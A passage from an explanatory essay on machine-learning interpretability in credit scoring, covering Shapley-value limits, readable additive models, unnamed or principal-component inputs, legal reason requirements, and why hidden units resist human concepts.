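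The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, whose boundary is straight, so curvature can't be the whole cause of the disagreement. With a straight boundary, every applicant has the same slope for number of accounts, but an applicant with the average number gets a Shapley value of 0 for that variable. Curvature probably adds to the disagreement, which was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression on both datasets.

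In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues had picked pairs with varying levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. In 86% of responses about how they handled disagreement, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

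*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. The lender could then control how much the methods disagree when it builds the model. Ana would get fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both fail to answer her question.

### What a Shapley value can't tell Ana

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gap between a Shapley value and Ana's question is general. Their theorem covers any method that gives each variable a number, called its attribution, and is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over a reference population. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, a variable's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties,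 and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

Suppose Ana wants to use such an attribution to tell whether one more account would raise or lower her score. By the theorem, if the model could be any member of a rich enough class, no method of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a guess. The method's guaranteed specificity is at most 1 − its guaranteed sensitivity, the same trade-off that a coin toss gives. A class is rich enough if it includes piecewise linear functions, as the class of large ReLU networks does.

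The lending example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the rule changes only for people with five accounts and stays the same for everyone with up to two. If Ben's score becomes 9, the average of his score and Ana's is 4, and Ana's Shapley value for accounts falls from 0 to −5. If Ben's score becomes −11, the average is −6 and her value rises to +5. In both cases, the rule is unchanged for Ana and anyone near her, and one more account would still get her the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any behaviour near a case with any attribution for it by adjusting the model far from that case.

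This result concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions can mislead in less extreme cases. For a simple family of one-variable models with randomly drawn parameters, they prove that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. They also tested neural networks trained on eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases, then raised and lowered one variable at a time by up to a tenth of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing at identifying which direction raised the output.

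Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. On images, every method performed close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often quite simple, which would keep a slope accurate over a longer distance.

People who use SHAP to predict the effect of a change can be misled, though in fairness to the method, nobody designed it for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

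Their advice is to decide what to find out, then query the model directly, many times if necessary. Ana could have the lender score her with two accounts, then three. This works well for one variable, but the number of evaluations needed grows quickly with more variables. Suppose we want to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs can shift a model's output by 1%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the inputs. For one variable, the paper's formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such a shift with five evaluations. For ten variables changing together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000.

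Another possible remedy is to give numbers to groups of variables. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one number per variable can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated variables, and that numbers for whole groups can avoid this failure.

### Reasons in a refusal letter

American lenders have to choose among such answers whenever they turn someone down, because the law requires them to state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines how a lender might do this with a complex model. The official guidance it quotes requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the curved rule, Ana and Ben could therefore get identical letters giving "number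 of open accounts" as the reason, although she needs more accounts and he needs fewer.

Shanklin and colleagues study a procedure proposed by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo. It groups related variables into factors, uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and reports the factors with the largest shares. The choice of profile can change which factor comes first. Compared with someone who earns 90,000 and has three accounts, Ana loses 6 points on income and 4 on accounts, so income would come first in her letter. Compared with someone who earns 30,000 and has two accounts, she loses 3 points on accounts and none on income. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the boundary, because applicants should learn from the letter where they fell short of approval.

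Interactions are harder to handle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each on its own.

Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so history and credit use get 2 each. A letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the record of credit use alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either problem in the letter. If that record were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

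Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. Suppose the penalty of 4 points applies when either problem is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting only one doesn't change the score, so the ranking would assign each problem zero effect, although correcting both would raise the score by 4 points.

The same structure explains why tests of explanations conflict. One common test removes the variables in an explanation and checks whether the score falls. Another keeps only those variables and checks whether the score stays the same. If a penalty applies only when two problems occur together, an explanation that includes just one of them does well on the first test and badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that checks predicted changes in the score, can rate opposite explanations as best. They conclude that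 people must choose a test that suits the explanation's purpose.

Their case is hypothetical, and they report no experiment on how often lenders' letters have this problem. But the arithmetic alone shows that a faithful explanation of a curved model can still leave out the most useful fact.

### Curves that people can read

We have not been able to sum up the curve in a single number so far, but the lender could simply show it to Ana. The lender's rule is an additive model, the sum of one function of income and one function of accounts. Two charts therefore describe it completely: a rising line for income and a hump for accounts that peaks at three. Ana is to the left of the peak and Ben is to the right, so each can see whether having more or fewer accounts would help.

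Schwartz and colleagues describe a modern version, the explainable boosting machine. For each variable in turn, the fitting procedure fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors and adds the tree to that variable's curve. It repeats this cycle many times in small steps. At the end, every variable has one stored curve, which anyone can plot. If the separate curves aren't enough, developers can also add a surface for each chosen pair of variables.

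Schwartz and colleagues tested how much accuracy this form loses, using LendingClub loans with 87 variables. They trained the models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.665. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many decision trees and allows interactions, scored 0.669, and the explainable boosting machine scored 0.674.

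Adding up to nine pairs of variables improved another measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%. Schwartz and colleagues also found that one of the interactions went against financial sense, because it suggested that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than low earners with large ones. This may still make sense, since an interaction term contains only what the separate curves leave over, and the total risk of a high earner with a small loan can still be low. But readers have to add two curves and a surface to find that out, so the chart is no longer easy to read.

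Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune their models thoroughly, and none of the three predicted default well. The comparison shows that a readable curve can match a complex model on these data, but both may have missed patterns that would improve their predictions.

### The home-equity test

A more detailed comparison comes from a public competition for explainable models that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018. The competition apparently used the same home-credit records that Bücker and colleagues used for their scorecard. The task was to predict from 23 variables whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and about half of the borrowers did.

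*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes an entry called a two-layer additive risk model. Its developers cut each variable into bands and gave each band points. Someone with an external risk estimate of 33, for example, gets 1.799 points of risk, the sum of five numbers that anyone can look up. They also sorted the 23 variables into ten groups, such as the length of the credit history. The calculation then has two layers:

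- In each group k, the model adds up the points and converts the total to a probability of default, r_k.
- It then computes b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀, with a constant b and weights α that can't be negative, and converts this sum to the final probability.

For many variables, the developers also fixed the direction in advance. A longer credit history, for instance, could never raise the predicted risk.

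The model is not strictly additive, because it converts each group's total to a probability before adding, so the effect of one variable depends a little on the others in its group. The developers therefore also tested a single-layer version, which is fully additive. The table shows the average accuracy over ten splits of the data, on the raw and banded columns.

| Model | Raw columns | Banded columns |
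|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | – | 73.8% |
| Single-layer additive risk model | – | 73.6% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network (two layers, sigmoid units) | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

Accuracy varied by about 2 points between splits, so the order of the top five means little. Comparing the columns is more informative. Banding, which lets the effect of each variable curve, raised logistic regression's accuracy by 3.2 points. XGBoost and the neural network could also model interactions between the banded variables, but they were no more accurate than logistic regression. On these data, nearly all the benefit of a curved boundary came from curves in single variables, which people can plot.

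The raw columns use −7, −8 and −9 as codes for missing values. This may have put some models at an unfair disadvantage, because a model that treats the codes as ordinary numbers has to learn that they mark missing values. The problem doesn't affect the comparison among models on banded columns.

Even simpler models came close to the best accuracy. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports an entry with two rules of three conditions each that was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best models. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* objects that such rules ignore most of an applicant's credit history and give only a yes or a no. In its tests, a rule model of this kind was 71.1% accurate but ranked applicants by risk much worse than the other models did.

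The competition also tested whether people could use the explanations. According to *AI Explainability 360*, FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. This directly tested the first of the four tasks, but with specialists rather than applicants like Ana.

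### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop the two-layer model, is a leading advocate of using readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She argues that a later explanation of an opaque model may differ from what the model computed, whereas a readable model's calculation is the explanation. In cases like lending, the readable model is also at most slightly less accurate, so there is little or nothing to gain by accepting that risk.

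The evidence above supports the claim about accuracy, at least for credit, but the claim doesn't hold for every credit model. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* reports a slight loss of accuracy when researchers constrained a credit model to make it easier to explain.

The main objection is that the argument depends on the data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which presents the two-layer model, acknowledges this. The paper calls it most important that each of FICO's 23 variables is interpretable by itself, and says that most methods tend to perform about equally well on data of this kind, perhaps after some preparation of the variables. People spent decades choosing quantities that predict repayment, and those quantities became the columns of a credit file. An image has no such columns. An additive model could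 give every pixel its own easily read curve, but a face can appear anywhere in the picture, so no single pixel carries much information about it.

The condition combines informative columns with meaningful headings. Accuracy depends on whether each column carries useful information separately, and deleting the headings wouldn't change that. Readability does depend on the headings, and so does part of the model's construction, because the developers needed to know what the columns meant before they could sort them into ten groups or require that a longer credit history never raise the risk.

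### The four tasks when the names remain

When the boundary curves, one applicant's weights are no longer enough to predict decisions for all the others, as they would be with a straight boundary. The slope of +4 in Ana's local explanation is wrong for everyone with a different number of accounts. Someone who has the lender's formula or its two charts can still predict decisions. For example, the applicant at (6, 5) scores 6 − 4 = 2 and gets the loan.

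When the boundary curves, working out how to reverse a decision takes a separate calculation for each person. Counterfactuals work well for this, as long as Ana also learns where to stop. The advice to her should be to open one more account, because if she hears only that more accounts help, she might open four, which would be too many.

The regulator can judge the hump as long as the chart's horizontal axis is labeled "open accounts". A lender could plausibly prefer borrowers with some experience of credit but not too many debts. If the rule contained many interactions, the regulator would have to judge combinations of variables, which even financial specialists may find hard to assess.

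The lender must now give different reasons to different people. Ana has too few accounts for her income, and Ben has too many for his. Each can check the reason and act on it, but if they compared letters, they might well think the lender had contradicted itself, unless it also showed them the curve.

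## What can be explained when the inputs have no names?

Ana could read the lender's curve because one axis was labeled "open accounts". The straight rule also used named variables. It approves anyone whose income, in tens of thousands, exceeds their number of accounts by at least 1. Without these names, the lender would make the same decisions, but people could explain less about them.

Anyone who studies financial data may have to work with unnamed inputs, because banks and card companies have to protect their customers' details. Two public datasets show different ways of protecting those details.

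### Hidden names and mixed columns

*Credit Approval* (Quinlan, 1987) contains 690 credit card applications, each with 15 input variables and an outcome marked + or −. Meaningless symbols replace all the original names and values to protect confidentiality. The variables are called A1 to A15, and their values are symbols too: A9 can be t or f, and A4 can be u, y, l or t. Each variable still appears to record one fact about the applicant. If someone who kept the original list told an applicant what A9 meant, the applicant could probably check whether their value was right.

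The original columns in a dataset on card fraud are harder to recover. *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) covers 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The inputs Time and Amount keep their meaning, but the other 28, V1 to V28, are principal components. The researchers say confidentiality prevents them from providing the original variables.

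A principal component is a weighted sum of the original variables. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain that the method creates new, uncorrelated variables that capture as much variance as possible, one after another. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the weighted sum of the original variables that varies most from case to case. The squares of its weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance.
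2. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first, find the one that varies most.
3. Continue in the same way, up to as many components as there were original variables.

Suppose two variables, x1 and x2, both have variance v and tend to rise together, with covariance c. The first component is then (x1 + x2)/√2, with variance v + c, and the second is (x1 − x2)/√2, with variance v − c. The method replaces the two variables with their sum and difference.

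### A simple rule in a variable nobody has a word for

Suppose the lender's two columns meet these conditions, and it publishes a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. Leaving out the √2 only changes the units. The old rule approved an applicant if x1 − x2 − 1 was at least 0, so the new rule approves an applicant if b is at least 1.

| Applicant | x1 | x2 | a | b | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Approve |
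| Ben | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 | Refuse |
| New applicant | 6 | 5 | 11 | 1 | Approve |

This boundary shows that a formula can be as simple as possible and still be unintelligible. The variable a has dropped out, so the rule only compares b with a threshold. Anyone can work through that calculation, so the rule easily meets Lipton's criterion of simulatability. But b is a person's income in tens of thousands minus their number of credit accounts, and there is no ordinary word for that quantity.

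The result doesn't depend on this particular example. The lender can recover the original variables from the new ones, because x1 = (a + b)/2 and x2 = (a − b)/2. The same is true of principal components in general, as long as none are discarded, because each original variable is a weighted sum of the components. Any boundary that is straight in the original variables is therefore straight in the components too, although the weights are different and the components lack the original names.

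It can also hide which column matters, because it ranks columns by how much they vary, without using data on who repaid. If v is 4 and c is 2, a accounts for three quarters of the total variance and b for one quarter. Analysts often shrink a dataset by keeping only the first few components, and an analyst who kept only a would discard everything this lender uses.

A decision stump trained on the fraud data comes close to a real version of "approve if b is at least 1", because it compares one column with one threshold. OpenML, a repository of datasets, lists error rates for the stump and other standard models on Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data. The stump misclassifies about 386 payments and a full decision tree about 152, while labelling every payment legitimate would misclassify 492. Nearly all the input columns are principal components, so the stump probably uses a mixture of the original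 variables that outsiders can't name.

Someone who knows how b was computed can explain it as the income left over if an applicant set aside 10,000 for each account. This explanation works well only because b combines just two variables. A component made from thirty variables would need a sentence with thirty clauses. Zytek and colleagues accordingly class principal components as unreadable unless they come with an explanation of the inputs they were made from.

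By contrast, Jolliffe and Cadima describe the method as a way of making large datasets more interpretable. The two views are compatible, because plotting two components instead of thirty variables makes it easier to see clusters and outliers but harder to say what the axes measure.

### What arithmetic can still do

Mixing the columns doesn't make prediction any harder. The new applicant has a b of 1 and gets the loan.

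It is also possible to calculate a change that would reverse a decision, but the person may not be able to make it. Ben's b is −2, so he needs 3 more. A program given only the two published columns might recommend raising b by 3 and leaving a at 8, since a has no effect on the decision. In the original variables, that means an income of 45,000 and three and a half accounts. Nobody can have half an account, but the program can't rule this out from columns a and b alone.

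Real components make the problem worse, because moving one while holding the others fixed usually requires changing many original variables at once, in fixed proportions. Some of those variables, such as age, may be impossible to change. Columns like Quinlan's don't mix variables, but an applicant told that A9 had to change from f to t still wouldn't know what to do.

### Seeing that a rule is wrong

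The pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective is the best-known case of a rule that people could see was wrong. They caught the error largely because the column was labeled "asthma".

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, so that hospitals could treat them at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, the networks ranked a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a program that learned explicit rules from the same kind of data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

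According to the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, questioning this rule required no medical training. The researchers noticed it and asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it probably came from the care these patients had received.

If the column had been headed V12, the rule would have read "V12 lowers risk". That wouldn't have looked odd, so no one would have had a reason to ask the doctors about it. Further testing wouldn't have helped much either, because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, and the model's predictions for them would have seemed right.

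Caruana and colleagues make a good argument that the discovery came from the readable form of the rules, not from the headings. The neural networks were also trained on a column for asthma, but nobody could see how they used it. The project's staff assumed that the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, as the rules had. They knew several ways to repair this, but they couldn't tell what else might need repair, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had learned the same pattern, and fixing it meant changing one weight. Catching this kind of error seems to require both a readable formula and a named column, and the neural networks had only the named column.

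Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, with some added pairs of variables, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. They found the asthma pattern again, and the charts also showed a lower predicted risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and said they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. The variable names helped the researchers decide what to investigate, but weren't enough to confirm the explanation.

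### Reasons that satisfy the law

Ben needs a reason he can understand and use, and in some cases the law entitles him to one. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them how to get them. It also rules out some answers, such as saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

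A letter telling Ben that his b was too low would come very close to that forbidden answer, because the score is just b − 1. The lender would do better to work back from b to income and accounts, and write about those. Regulation B's sample form includes the phrase "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is close to what a low b means. To write a proper letter, the lender has to know how b was calculated, so it can't write one if it bought b from another company without the formula.

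The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

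That suggestion is close to a counterfactual, such as "You would have got the contract if your V2 had been 3 lower." This shows the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but she couldn't recognise V2 as anything about herself. The Court was not ruling on unnamed variables, but its demand that the explanation be intelligible suggests that the arithmetic alone would not be enough.

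The judgment also covers secrecy, which is the usual motive for removing names. A company that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

### When someone else keeps the names

The person who builds a model and the person who could name its variables may work for different organisations. This can affect which models researchers explain. In *Privacy-preserving Federated Adversarial Domain Adaptation over Feature Groups for Interpretability*, Kang, He and colleagues (2021) developed a method for companies that want to train a model together without sharing their data. They intended it for finance, where they say people need to be able to interpret models.

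The paper tests its method's accuracy on loans from an online lender, with 162 variables after processing. The researchers knew which broad group many of these variables belonged to, such as education or social networks, but not what each one meant. To demonstrate that people could interpret the model, they switched to census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, because, they say, the meanings of the loan variables were anonymised. So the paper reports how accurately the method predicts defaults, but its example of an explanation is not about lending.

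Even the census explanation is only partly readable. Gender and capital gains are among the five most influential variables, but the other three are mixtures that the model learned. One is labeled "emp-demo" because it combines employment and demographic information. The analysis found that a high emp-demo value goes with a prediction of high income, but a reader can't tell from the label what kind of job or person has a high value.

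Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, proposes keeping the names separate from the model. The data owner keeps the original records and runs an encoder, a neural network that turns each record into a few numbers. Only these numbers go to the outside party that trains and runs the model, and Samuelson claims to prove that nobody could reconstruct the original records from them.

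Samuelson tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression recognised 92.4% of them from the 784 pixels, and 98.6% from just two encoded numbers per image. The encoder's training helps explain the improvement, because it had already grouped images of the same digit together and left little for logistic regression to do. Digits are also a much easier test than loans, and Samuelson is an executive at a technology company, Integrated Quantum Technologies. Still, the result is an extreme case of the lender's b, since the boundaries are straight but neither of the two numbers has a name.

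An outside firm that ran such a model for the lender could predict decisions without being able to explain them. The lender could still find some reasons by experiment. It could raise Ben's income by 10,000 in the original record, encode it again and see whether the decision changed. If it did, Ben would have a counterfactual in terms he knows, and the outside firm would never have seen his income. The lender would have to repeat this for each change it wanted to test, and the results would apply only to Ben's case.

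### Names that don't help

The experience of Zytek and colleagues suggests that the lender would have to do more than put the headings back. They worked with specialists in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, surgery and satellite monitoring, and report that confusion about the variables was a major obstacle to using the model in all five fields. The clearest case is the child-welfare model, which had hundreds of plainly worded variables. They rely mostly on examples and don't report how common each kind of confusion was, but the examples show that a named variable can still confuse people in several ways.

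- The name may be a code. "M_miss_DOB" is unreadable to most people, while "Mother is missing date of birth" is readable.
- The wording may be unnatural. The screeners preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings" followed by FALSE.
- The quantity may not be one that people reason about. Everyone can read "log(humidity)", but few people have a feel for it.
- The link with the outcome may be a mystery. One expert saw that two missing parental birth dates lowered a child's predicted risk, and couldn't imagine why that would protect anyone.

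The last case resembles the asthma rule, which seemed wrong because the expert understood the variable. This kind of confusion can be useful because it gives people something to investigate, whereas confusion over a code or an awkward phrase only wastes their time.

Some specialists wanted the data behind a variable more than a better name for it. Security analysts had a model that flagged suspicious computers from summary figures, such as the number of failed requests for internet addresses. They found the original logs more useful because they had to investigate the specific addresses a computer had requested. Zytek and colleagues therefore suggest keeping two versions of the variables, one for the model and one for people. The version for people might undo a rescaling or show ages as infant, toddler and teenager. Zytek and colleagues admit that explanations using this version may describe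 what the model computes less accurately.

Researchers rarely define what they expect from a variable. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers from 19 leading conferences and journals that mentioned interpretable features or something equivalent. Of the 49 that claimed to produce such features, only 18 concretely defined them. Of all 106, 30 gave any definition or measure, and only one tested it on users. Seven of the 30 defined an interpretable feature as one that people had chosen or built, or one similar to these. The child-welfare variables that confused the screeners would have met that definition.

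### Names that mislead

A name can also mislead by suggesting more than the numbers support. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned his fellow AI researchers about this. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, summarises one mistake the paper ridicules, the "wishful mnemonic", in which programmers name part of a program after what they would like it to do rather than what it does.

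The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's central passage, as quoted by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. McDermott argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to prove, and may mislead many people, himself most of all. He advises the researcher to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it performs some part of understanding.

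The lender could try this on b. Suppose a consultant relabels it "financial resilience". The rule now approves applicants with enough financial resilience, which sounds sensible, and the lender tells Ben in his letter that he lacks it. If b were labelled G0034 instead, we would know only that it goes up by 1 for every 10,000 of income and down by 1 for every account. It doesn't change if Ben has large savings or is about to lose his job, so nothing about how it is calculated would lead us to call it "resilience".

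Someone may even choose a misleading name deliberately. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending for black defendants. A developer could fold race into a broad variable called "socioeconomic factors", and an explanation using that variable would hide the effect of race. A code such as "V7" would be safer here, because a regulator would at least know to ask what it meant.

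Input variables are less exposed to this danger than the parts of a program, because their names usually come from the people who collected the data rather than from someone with a model to defend. But names given in good faith can mislead too. In the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues used, the heart rate column has a value of 0 for 91% of patients. The researchers found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. They concluded that 0 apparently stood for a rate that was normal or had not been measured, so a more accurate name for the column might be "heart rate, if abnormal".

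## Why do a network's internal variables not line up with human concepts?

We can make the lender's curved boundary straight without changing any decision. The lender's score is s = x1 − (x2 − 3)², where x1 is income in tens of thousands and x2 is the number of open accounts. If we define h = (x2 − 3)², the score becomes s = x1 − h, a weighted sum of two variables, and the boundary x1 − h = 0 is a straight line in x1 and h.

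| Applicant | x1 | x2 | h | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | Refuse |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 | −1 | Refuse |
| New applicant | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Approve |

The rule is now as easy to calculate as the first. The weight on h is −1 for every applicant, so 10,000 more income always offsets one more unit of h. Anyone who knows an applicant's x1 and h can predict the decision by subtraction.

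But h isn't on the application form, and the lender has no word for it. Ana and Ben now have identical values, so the lender would send them both the same letter, saying "Your h is too high for your income." Ana could lower her h by opening an account and Ben by closing one, but neither could work that out from the numbers 3 and 4. A regulator couldn't judge whether penalising h is sensible without finding out how the lender computes it. That is easy here because h is computed from one named column by a short formula. Even so, the lender has exchanged one difficulty for another, because straightening the curved boundary meant replacing a named variable with one that nobody named.

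### Where a network puts the curve

A neural network's hidden units transform the inputs nonlinearly, and its final score is usually a weighted sum of the last layer's units. The decision boundary is therefore straight in the space of those learned variables, however much it curves in the space of the inputs.

Language models, which predict the next word of a text, end in the same way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and the score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of that list. The boundary between "king" and "queen" is where their sums are equal, and it is again straight, so the earlier layers have to do any nonlinear computation needed to separate the two words.

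We can see where the curve went in the small network that imitates the lender's rule. It has three hidden units, u1 = max(0, x2 − 2), u2 = max(0, x2 − 3) and u3 = max(0, x2 − 4). For anyone with one to five accounts,

h = 7 − 3·x2 + 2·(u1 + u2 + u3)

Ben's units have the values 3, 2 and 1, so his h is 7 − 15 + 12 = 4. Ana's units are all 0, so her h is 7 − 3 = 4. None of the three units equals h, which exists only as a combination of them and x2. Researchers call this a distributed representation because the quantity is a pattern over several units.

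These three units still have fairly plain meanings, such as the number of accounts beyond the second. A unit that takes a weighted sum of 23 credit variables and replaces negative results with 0 would be much harder to describe.

### Training checks only the output

The lender's files have no column for the correct value of a hidden unit, and the loss function compares only the score with the outcome. A hidden unit can therefore end up with any values that help the score match the outcome.

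In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) wrote that hidden units in early networks represent neither inputs nor outputs, so nothing specifies what their values should be. Nobody measured anything to produce a hidden unit, so it has no ready-made name, unlike the column "open accounts", which was named by the people who counted the accounts. Quite different sets of hidden units can also compute the same function.

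This explains why hidden units have no names, but not why people find them hard to name afterwards. A unit might learn to track a human concept without anyone specifying it, if the concept helps predict the outcome. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that clearly detect curves, but says such units seem to be rare in large language models. Many units in those models are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things.

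### Smolensky's argument

The cognitive scientist Smolensky gave a general reason to expect a mismatch between a network's variables and human concepts. He was writing about human intuition, in which he included perception, fluent speech and most other skilled performance. Researchers had usually modelled intuition with programs that apply rules to symbols that each stand for something people have a word for. He wanted to explain what it would mean to model it with a network instead.

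A network's state is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Each unit only takes a weighted sum of other units' values and transforms the result. Everything the network has learned is stored in the weights.

Smolensky argues that a symbolic program can use simple meanings because it performs complicated operations on them, but a network's operations are simple, so its meanings have to be more complicated. He therefore rejects the simplest way to give a network meaning, which is to let each unit stand for what a word stands for and have the weights measure how closely the concepts are associated. He allows that this might explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge grammar.

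Smolensky proposes the *subconceptual unit hypothesis*, which holds that a concept people consciously use corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. He calls this approach "subsymbolic" because the units are smaller than the symbols in older AI programs.

A network's formula specifies how its units affect one another, but an analyst has to work out how whole patterns of unit activity affect one another, usually only approximately. Smolensky concludes that a complete, formal and precise description of intuition is generally feasible only at the level of units, below the level of concepts.

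An accurate explanation then has to change vocabulary partway through, which he calls a "dimensional shift", a term borrowed from Haugeland. He compares it with physics, where the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of molecules, yet we can speak of the temperature of a gas but not of a single molecule. An ordinary chess program involves no such shift, because we can describe the parts that generate and evaluate moves in the language of chess.

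His main example is a model by Rumelhart and McClelland that turns English verbs into their past tenses. People would describe its task with words such as "go" and "went". Inside the model, "go" is a large pattern over fine properties of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

The model also illustrates how an explanation changes when it refers to connections instead of words. Young children often say "went" correctly, later switch to "goed", and then return to "went". If a child has stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it is hard to see why they would lose it. Smolensky proposes that the same connections handle all the verbs. They produce "went" reliably while the child knows only a few, mostly irregular verbs. As the child learns many regular verbs, the connections that add "-ed" become strong enough to override the old ones, and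 the child needs more practice to correct this.

The example shows that a concept can be a pattern over many units, but it is weaker evidence about learned variables than it looks, because those units didn't get their meanings through training. The modellers took the sound properties from existing phonetic theory, so a phonetician could name every one of them. Smolensky listed the analysis of trained hidden units as a separate method, and said that work on such methods had so far had at best modest success.

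### How much Smolensky claimed

Smolensky thought that ordinary concepts could describe networks usefully, but he expected such descriptions to be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared them to classical mechanics, which is useful although quantum mechanics is more accurate. He also thought that when people consciously follow a rule, a description in concepts could be reasonably precise.

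The comparison with heat may sound too reassuring. Temperature is a good summary because most questions about a gas don't depend on what each molecule does, but Smolensky points out that questions about networks are different. They are like asking a physicist for the paths of 20 particular particles among 10,000, with 10,000 different masses and 500,000 different forces between them. Ben's question is of this kind because he wants to know what happened in his own case.

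The last step of the argument also doesn't follow from the one before it, because a quantity that is a pattern over many units may still follow an exact law. In the lender's small network, h is a pattern over x2 and three hidden units, yet s = x1 − h holds exactly for everyone with one to five accounts. Smolensky's conclusion also requires the patterns to affect one another in ways that no simple law at their own level captures. He expected this to be true of intuition, but his article states his position more than it defends it, and he thought a serious test was probably at least a decade away.

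### Three concepts in two units

Elhage and colleagues propose that a network can represent more concepts than it has units if it lets their patterns overlap, which they call *superposition*. Patterns that overlap can interfere with one another.

Suppose the lender's network needs to keep track of three rare facts about an applicant: a recent bankruptcy, a disputed debt and income from abroad. It has only two hidden units for them. We can draw the two units as the axes of a plane and represent each fact by an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows:

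- bankruptcy: (1, 0)
- disputed debt: (−0.5, 0.87)
- income from abroad: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds up the arrows for whichever facts are true. The first unit therefore has the value 1 for a bankruptcy alone and −0.5 for either of the other facts alone. It responds to all three, so no single label fits it.

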